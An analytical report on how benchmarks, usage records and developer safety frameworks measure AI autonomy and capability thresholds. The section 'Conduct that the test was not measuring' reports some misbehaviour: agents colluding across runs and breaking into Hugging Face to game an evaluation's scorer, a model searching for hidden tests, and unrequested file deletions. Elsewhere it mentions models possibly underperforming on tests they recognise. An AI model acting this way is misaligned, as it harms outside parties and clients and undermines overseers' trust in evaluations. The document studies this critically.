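GDPval includes a calculation that bears directly on autonomy, because it compares using a model's work unchecked with checking it first. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and, if it is not good enough, does the task personally. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional would take alone. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 0.39, T comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes.

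A model that is 90 times as fast as a person therefore saves only about 11 percent of the person's time once someone checks its work. At these review times, a model needs a win rate of about 28 percent to save any time, so GPT-4o, at 12.5 percent, would have wasted time. The calculation underestimates the savings in some ways, because it assumes that the professional starts over after a bad result and leaves out the time a supervisor would spend checking a human colleague's work. But it also leaves out the consequences of a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses.

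Other experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to judge how bad the failures were. They most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23 percent of the ratings they thought GPT-5's version was better. They rated about 29 percent of the failures as unfit for use, including about 3 percent as catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The catastrophic failures made up less than 2 percent of all GPT-5's work, but an office that sent out 200 such documents a week unchecked could still send three or four with catastrophic errors.

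### How much of the rise is due to better models

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 had completed 6.3 percent. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. The percentages correspond to about 38, 20 and 15 projects out of 240, so sampling error alone gives Fable 5 a range of about 11 to 20 percent. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real. At launch, by contrast, Manus led Gemini 2.5 Pro by six projects to two, which is weak evidence of which was better.

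Fable 5 also worked under better conditions than the agents of 2025. The launch evaluations allowed $30 per project. In the new round, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also acted as a demanding client, sending the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Nobody has run the 2025 models with the new setup, so the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent combines better models and better scaffolds in unknown proportions. The change in setup also suggests that the first results understated what the 2025 models could do.

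The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, and the result gives regulators reason for caution about automating this kind of test. The researchers adjusted the judge until it matched human decisions on four earlier entries, which people had accepted 3.3 percent of the time, and then used it to evaluate the work of two new models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
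|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

A trigger set at 15 percent would have caught both models under the AI judge's grading but neither under human grading. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking progress. It was bad at using professional software to inspect the work, and the agents were bad at using such software too. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface detail. An evaluator who opened the 3D file would have seen this at once.

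APEX-Agents scores rose faster, but Mercor has changed the benchmark along the way. Mercor had reported Gemini 3.5 Flash in the lead with 49.6 percent. In July, its *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* announced a new leader with 43.5 percent, so the tasks, the scoring or the software must have changed in between. A trigger at 45 percent would have applied to Gemini 3.5 Flash but not to Opus 5, which Mercor ranked above it. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools agents use, mentions a July revision of the software and warns that its own scores cannot be compared directly with the public ones. By September Mercor had released version 1.1 of the benchmark.

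On that version, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 56.3 percent of the tasks, the highest share of any model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 82.4 percent (±4.3 points) on single attempts, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. Scores also vary by profession. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports a top score of 67.3 percent in consulting and 55.7 percent in investment banking, whereas in January the banking score was higher.

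Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval with an AI judge and no human work for comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 rating points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that the judge would prefer Sol's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra beat Sol by more than 50 points with the same scaffold. Astra's lead on the games therefore did not predict better office work, at least by this measure.

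GDPval is also ageing in a way that a static exam does not, because over half its tasks rely on live web research. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 percent of the tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. One is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier now that those months are over.

### Open-ended trials

Some researchers now run open-world evaluations instead of building large sets of tasks. They give an agent one substantial job in a real setting and study closely what happens. The CRUX project's *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent built and published an app with minimal human intervention. A benchmark of programming problems could not have shown this, because publishing an app involves a lot besides writing code.

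Kirgis and colleagues ran two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind AI papers that had not yet been published, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

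A single success proves that something is possible, which may be all a regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs to know. But it gives almost no information about how often the agent would succeed. An agent that publishes such an app in only one of every ten attempts still has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on its first, and a research team may be more likely to write about an attempt that worked.

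Two rejections are similarly weak evidence of inability. If the authors accepted half of the agents' results on questions like these, they would still reject two in a row a quarter of the time. The judges had also spent months on the same questions, so they were very well informed but not impartial. The more useful finding is that the agents could write and run the code but did not produce research that experts in the question would accept, which a score for the engineering alone would not have shown.

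Mercor has tried to measure a success rate on similar work. Its *APEX Benchmarks* describes OpenWorldEngineer as a set of long engineering and research problems that an agent must solve from end to end, and reports a top score of 54.6 percent, give or take 8.4 points, for Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark scores each solution on inputs the agent has not seen, which protects well against memorised answers but limits it to problems where such a check is possible. Neither of the rejections in the Kirgis study came from a check of this kind.

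### What usage records can show

Developers also have records of what their agents do at work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people intervened in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Counting all of those successes as autonomous would overstate the number of tasks the agents completed without help by more than a factor of two. The figure also excludes failed tasks. If agents had succeeded on 60 percent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 percent without help.

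The same record could understate what the agents can do. An engineer who steps in after three hours may have prevented a failure, or may have impatiently interrupted an agent that would have recovered. Usage records mix what a system can do with what its users allow. *Levels of AGI* distinguishes the two in its definitions. A bank might require a person to approve every action of an agent that rarely makes mistakes, while a hobbyist lets a much worse one run all night. If average unsupervised running time doubles in a year, the agents may have improved, or their users may have become more trusting or more careless. To tell these apart, researchers would have to withhold a random sample of interventions and let the agent continue, in a setting where its mistakes would do no harm.

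Records of output avoid some of this difficulty because they count what the work produced. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. They found no matching increase in downloads. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

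One possible reason is that reviewing and testing have not sped up along with writing code, which would fit the GDPval calculation. Programmers may also be using the easily written code for minor improvements that do not justify a new release, or the releases may be still to come. None of these figures measures autonomy directly, because people were directing the work. But a benchmark that counted completed pieces of code would have registered most of the 180 percent, while the 30 percent is a better estimate for a regulator who cares about effects on the economy.

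The market that the Remote Labor Index samples has also changed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, and that projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours of work. Clients do not appear to have simply replaced freelancers with agents. This is weak evidence about agents' abilities, though, because clients may not know what agents can do or may not trust them. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that adoption figures in general lag behind ability, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they worked, so they tested models directly.

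### Conduct that the test was not measuring

So far most of these errors have made systems look more autonomous than they were. The clearest opposite error came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

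METR judged that the agents were trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and not primarily to steal the answers. The attack was therefore a form of gaming, like GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden tests in METR's own tasks, but on a very different scale and against a company outside the test. Evaluators would normally trust a high score less because of gaming, but here the gaming was better evidence of autonomy than the score could have been. The agents had worked together to pursue a goal over many steps in a real setting, without human help, none of which the evaluation was designed to measure.

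The incident also undermines the statistics of such a test, because runs that share information are not independent. An evaluator who runs an agent 1,200 times expects a very precise average, since chance errors largely cancel out across independent runs. If the correlation between any two runs were only 0.1, the average would be about as precise as one from ten independent runs (1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1) = 9.9).

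One incident supports only limited conclusions. These agents were in a hacking evaluation, where their task was to look for weaknesses, and a system asked to prepare a quote for medical equipment might never do anything similar. It is also unclear whether any of the agents would have attempted the attack alone. We can't estimate how often such incidents occur without knowing how many comparable evaluations passed without trouble.

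Even so, agents take unrequested actions other than hacking tests. No APEX-Agents task asked the agent to delete anything, but Vidgen and colleagues found deleted files in 36 of their 30,720 runs, or 0.12 percent. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of the 36. The grader receives a log of the agent's changes, but the checklists cover only what the task requires, so an agent could delete a client's only copy of a contract and still pass. At the overall rate, a company that ran such an agent 10,000 times a month could expect deletions in about a dozen runs.

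### Where the errors ran in each direction

Tests overstated autonomy when a person had done part of the job. On GDPval, the expert who wrote the instructions had already found out what the client wanted and gathered the material, and GPT-5 did worse without some of that help. In OpenAI's records, an engineer had often stepped in. The AI judge of freelance work made a related mistake by passing work that a careful client would have found below standard.

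Tests understated autonomy when evaluators limited what the agent could use, as in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, or recorded only what they had asked for, as with the Hugging Face attack. Unlike commissioned work, the attack did not need a client to accept the result. Each attempt to get into the computer either succeeded or failed, the agents could keep trying, and one success among hundreds of attempts was enough for all the agents.

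This may explain how systems of the same year could break into a well-known technology company and still fail to satisfy a client on more than four in five freelance projects. The freelance work needed one acceptable result, judged by a person whose standards the brief only partly stated. If that is the main difference, a regulator can take very little reassurance from a low score on professional work about hacking, or about any other harm that an agent can attempt repeatedly and check for itself.

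## How AI developers decide that a threshold has been reached

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves whether a system has reached a capability threshold. They write the thresholds into a safety framework and announce each decision in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR review of twelve such frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

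### Words, tests and a judgement

Developers usually state a threshold in words, run a set of tests, and then judge what the results mean. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the threshold for AI research concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic rated the model's research abilities level with or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1. It then made two judgements that no single test score could have settled: that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI.

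Developers can make a much shorter argument for a model that is weaker than one they have already assessed. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold. But any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 would also affect the conclusion about Sonnet 5.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones is riskier when each model is slightly stronger than the last. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model's ability to speed up research was in line with current trends. A model can be on trend and still cross a threshold because small gains compound, and five successive increases of 15 percent roughly double a quantity.

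### When a rule-out test stops working

While models are weak, developers can rely on rule-out tests. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a new system has a dangerous ability. A system with the ability would pass the test 95 percent of the time. Only 10 percent of early systems without it would pass, but that share eventually rises to 90 percent as developers improve the skills that the test happens to use. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system has the ability after each result.

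| Result | When 10% of harmless systems pass | When 90% of harmless systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| System fails | 1% | 11% |
| System passes | 70% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, a pass barely changes the evaluators' initial estimate of about 20 percent, and even a failure is much less reassuring than it used to be.

In May 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it provisionally treated the model as having crossed that threshold. The same problem later arose with AI research. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by that summer. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though less confidently than before.

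### From pass rates to the pace of research

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical threshold for autonomy. A model that succeeded at 50 percent of a listed set of tasks would count as showing early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic later replaced this with thresholds about AI research, including one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

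OpenAI's 2023 framework covered autonomy. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's warning that a system able to improve itself could cause a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to react to. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had separate thresholds for models that could acquire resources and sustain copies of themselves, and for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

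All three companies now have a threshold about the pace of AI progress. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Developer | Version | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Progress at twice the rate expected without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
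| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

For a regulator worried about runaway progress, a threshold based on how much AI speeds up progress is closer to the feared harm than a pass rate on a list of tasks. But it is much harder to measure. A tester can run 50 tasks in a week, but measuring the speedup requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

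Anthropic has also changed the baseline for its AI research threshold. Up to version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it compared progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024. The April version compares it with how fast progress would be now if AI contributed little to research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated AI research threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. The new baseline is better for judging AI's effect on progress, but it is largely a matter of opinion, while anyone with the data can check the historical rate.

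### Asking the staff

As tests of AI research saturated, Anthropic began surveying its employees about whether models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. Staff have used the models for weeks on real projects, with the unclear instructions and changing goals that benchmarks leave out. They are also likely to notice if a model repeatedly fails at something nobody thought to test.

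A small survey can miss dissent. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answer no, as many as 14 percent of the staff could still think the answer is yes (0.86^20 is about 5 percent). The more serious problem is that people misjudge how AI affects their own work. Programmers in METR's first productivity trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in the company and know what a yes would mean for it.

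The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews that METR used in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

According to Anthropic's policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose half the time needed to get a result is spent on human work and half on waiting for experiments. If the human work becomes 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 percent of the original, so results arrive only about 1.85 times as fast.

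Asking whether a model could replace a researcher can also miss the effect that matters, which is how much the model speeds up research. METR found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. The company's progress could therefore double even if every employee truthfully said that the model couldn't do a junior colleague's job.

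### Two near misses at a line of 2

Anthropic's expert trials for biological risk compare scores with and without a model's help, and Anthropic set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning level. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, both below that level. Anthropic then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and found that it made more critical errors.

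These small-sample results were published without confidence intervals, so the apparent rise towards 2 and the later fall may both be noise. In a hypothetical trial with ten participants in each arm and a standard deviation of 40 percent of the mean score, a measured ratio of 1.97 between the arms' mean scores would have a 95 percent range of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. A model with a true ratio of 2.2 would measure below 2 about 31 percent of the time. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may recognise the trial as a test and underperform.

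Setting the line in advance still had some value, because the company could not move it after seeing the results. But Anthropic did not treat 1.97 as a clear pass, and described the case for ruling out its higher biological threshold as "less clear" for Opus 4.5. That seems fair for a number so close to the line. Applying the rule mechanically would have meant treating 1.97 as safe and 2.01 as dangerous.

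The second near miss concerned the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version that METR read. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

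### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

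Whether a 1.9-fold speed-up crosses the threshold depends partly on how one reads the policy. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That falls short of the "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" that Anthropic looked for in the Opus 5.5 card. But the April policy requires only that the total rate double and that AI be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. On that reading, the relevant figure is 1.9, just short of double.

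The baseline matters just as much, because a modest assumption about past progress can change whether a threshold is judged to have been reached. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, when AI was already helping with some research. If that help had sped up progress in the earlier period by 10 percent, progress would now be about 2.1 times the rate expected without AI.

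Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out how much depends on unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is much harder to defend once the internal models are included.

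This shows a weakness in using system cards for such a threshold, because a card describes one released model, while the threshold concerns the pace of a whole company, which may already be using stronger models that nobody outside has seen. The September cards reported that external testing agreed with Anthropic's assessments. This is compatible with METR's November conclusion, because by then METR had far more internal data and newer models to examine.

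### Precaution without proof

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, but it treated the model as High. It did the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic reasoned similarly in its provisional decision on Claude Opus 4, so both companies have erred on the side of caution about biological risk.

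Precaution makes sense when missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, a developer should add the safeguards whenever the chance that they are needed exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Once a rule-out test can no longer bring that chance below 2 percent, the developer has enough reason to act, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

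This practice tells outsiders that the safeguards are on but not whether the model needs them. It also lets the company decide when precaution applies. Anthropic added biological safeguards under uncertainty, yet in August it publicly reported an acceleration below 2 while privately considering a higher figure plausible. If it had applied the standard OpenAI used for GPT-5 to AI research, it would probably have treated the threshold as crossed. It would then have had to meet that threshold's stronger requirements, which, according to Rodriguez, include making its models harder to steal and monitoring activity throughout its own AI development.

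Developers also need to have set a threshold before they can apply it as a precaution. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in the same month, did so in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards under its framework. Mythos Preview's better result triggered no procedure in Anthropic's policy, because the policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic still evaluates cyber capabilities and restricts access to some of them, but it has not formally committed to doing so.

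### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want to replace such differences with common minimum thresholds. For misuse, they start from the harm expected in a year:

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The harm attributable to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, added up over every type of attack.

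In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year. Without AI, 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the expected annual harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million. An AI system then raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 6 percent, which increases expected harm to $450 million, $350 million more than without AI. If restricting the system to vetted customers cut the added harm to a fifth, or $70 million, a regulator willing to accept $100 million of added harm could allow restricted access but not public release.

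The calculation can also start with a tolerable level of harm and work back to a capability threshold. If there are 1,500 attempts and each success causes $5 million in damage, the extra harm reaches a limit of $100 million when the success rate is about 2.7 percent. The regulator would then look for a test score that corresponds to that rate. But if each success causes $10 million in damage, the extra attempts alone add $100 million, and the system reaches the limit without raising the success rate. A wrong estimate of the damage per success can therefore make the threshold useless.

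Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their inputs for cybersecurity are illustrative, and they chose the figures for individual attack types to add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime damage, which is $500 billion a year with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. They do not propose a usable threshold for biology because there are almost no past attacks against which to check the estimates.

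Under the proposed cyber trigger, a model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed the whole simulated network attack at a non-zero rate, using a budget of 100 million tokens. This trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. The specified interval (Clopper–Pearson) does not provide this protection, because its lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The opposite error is also likely, since a model that succeeds a tenth of the time would fail all ten attempts in 35 percent of tests.

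### Deriving a threshold from a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues think it is currently impossible to estimate expected harm for AI research, because nothing comparable has happened before. They instead look for a level of acceleration common to the three companies' thresholds.

The derivation compares the companies' thresholds by counting progress beyond the normal trend. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which yields one extra year's worth. OpenAI's is progress at five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, the extra progress is (5 − 1) × 3/12, which is also one year's worth. The two thresholds then represent the same amount of extra progress, provided both companies start from the same normal rate. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either.

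They choose the five-fold version as the common minimum because it takes a more capable system to trigger it. To apply it, they measure the rate of progress between two of a company's leading models as

r = (new score − old score) / time between releases,

using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its normal rate over three months or more.

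Claude Mythos Preview, released on April 7, 2026, scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 152 just 61 days earlier, but that interval was too short, so Anterola and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. Scores therefore rose at a rate of (161 − 145) / 134 × 365, or 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they used the 16-point rise over the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold of 5. Measured from Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.29, which is also below the threshold.

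Small errors in the data would not change this verdict. Anterola and colleagues extracted the scores from Anthropic's system card and warn that they are imprecise. If each of the two score differences were off by up to two points, the ratio would be between about 2.1 and 3.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 for the ratio to reach 5.

A more serious flaw is that the rule doesn't add up extra progress over time. A company that doubled its rate of progress for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress, but its ratio would stay at 2 and it would never cross the five-fold threshold. The two thresholds are equivalent only if the faster progress lasts for a particular length of time. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a ratio of 1.9 sustained for about a year, is close to the company's own threshold but less than halfway to the supposedly common five-fold threshold. A rule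 that added up the extra progress would avoid this problem. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about 10 points above trend after 134 days, or roughly 60 percent of an extra year's progress.

The method also uses public release dates when internal ones are unavailable, so a company could lower its measured rate by holding a model back. It detects acceleration only after the fact, because the progress that produced a new model happened before that model could help with research. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay in exchange for a minimum standard that every company could agree to.

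### What outsiders have been able to check

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Anthropic's report of February 2026. The outside reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

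In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is supposed to give warning before the danger becomes severe. A company would defeat that purpose if it treated low risk as evidence that its models had not crossed the threshold.

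METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state when a redaction had affected an important finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

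That defence is reasonable for research methods, but less so for a verdict. Anthropic could publish its estimate of the acceleration, with a range, without explaining how it achieved the speed-up. In August it withheld from the public the view that a factor above 2 was plausible, although a rival could make very little use of that information.

METR takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The arrangement still depended on Anthropic's consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They propose four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches at most the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's autumn work, which used interviews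 and internal data, seems to have gone some way towards the second. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is feasible yet.

Other developers have published less information. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests, and notes that Google's account often mentioned a test without giving the result. He found several such gaps in Anthropic's card too.

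### Judgement or a fixed number

One clear advantage of judgement over a fixed number is that it can adapt when a test stops being useful. An official would learn very little about the models of 2026 from a 50 percent pass rate on the autonomy tasks of 2023. Anthropic moved on to staff surveys and measures of research speed without waiting for a legislature to change the rule. Developers can also use judgement to act when no threshold requires it. Shortly after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he described the delay as precautionary and not a response to any incident.

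But the company making the judgement has reasons to avoid a positive finding, which can bring expensive security work, slower releases and worried investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR was assessing it. Anthropic does not appear to always decide in its own favour. It treated Opus 4 as over a threshold without proof that it was, disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards, and gave METR the data that cast doubt on its August statement. Even so, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has changed a test or baseline to improve it or to avoid an inconvenient answer.

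Gekker and colleagues say experts should be able to agree, once the results are in, on whether a system has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's twofold test does not meet that standard, since Cotra and the company reached different conclusions from overlapping evidence. A developer could come closer to meeting it, and still keep its freedom to judge, by publishing some decisions before the next assessment: which index it will use, which period is the baseline, how it will count unreleased models, and what it will do if the confidence interval includes 2.
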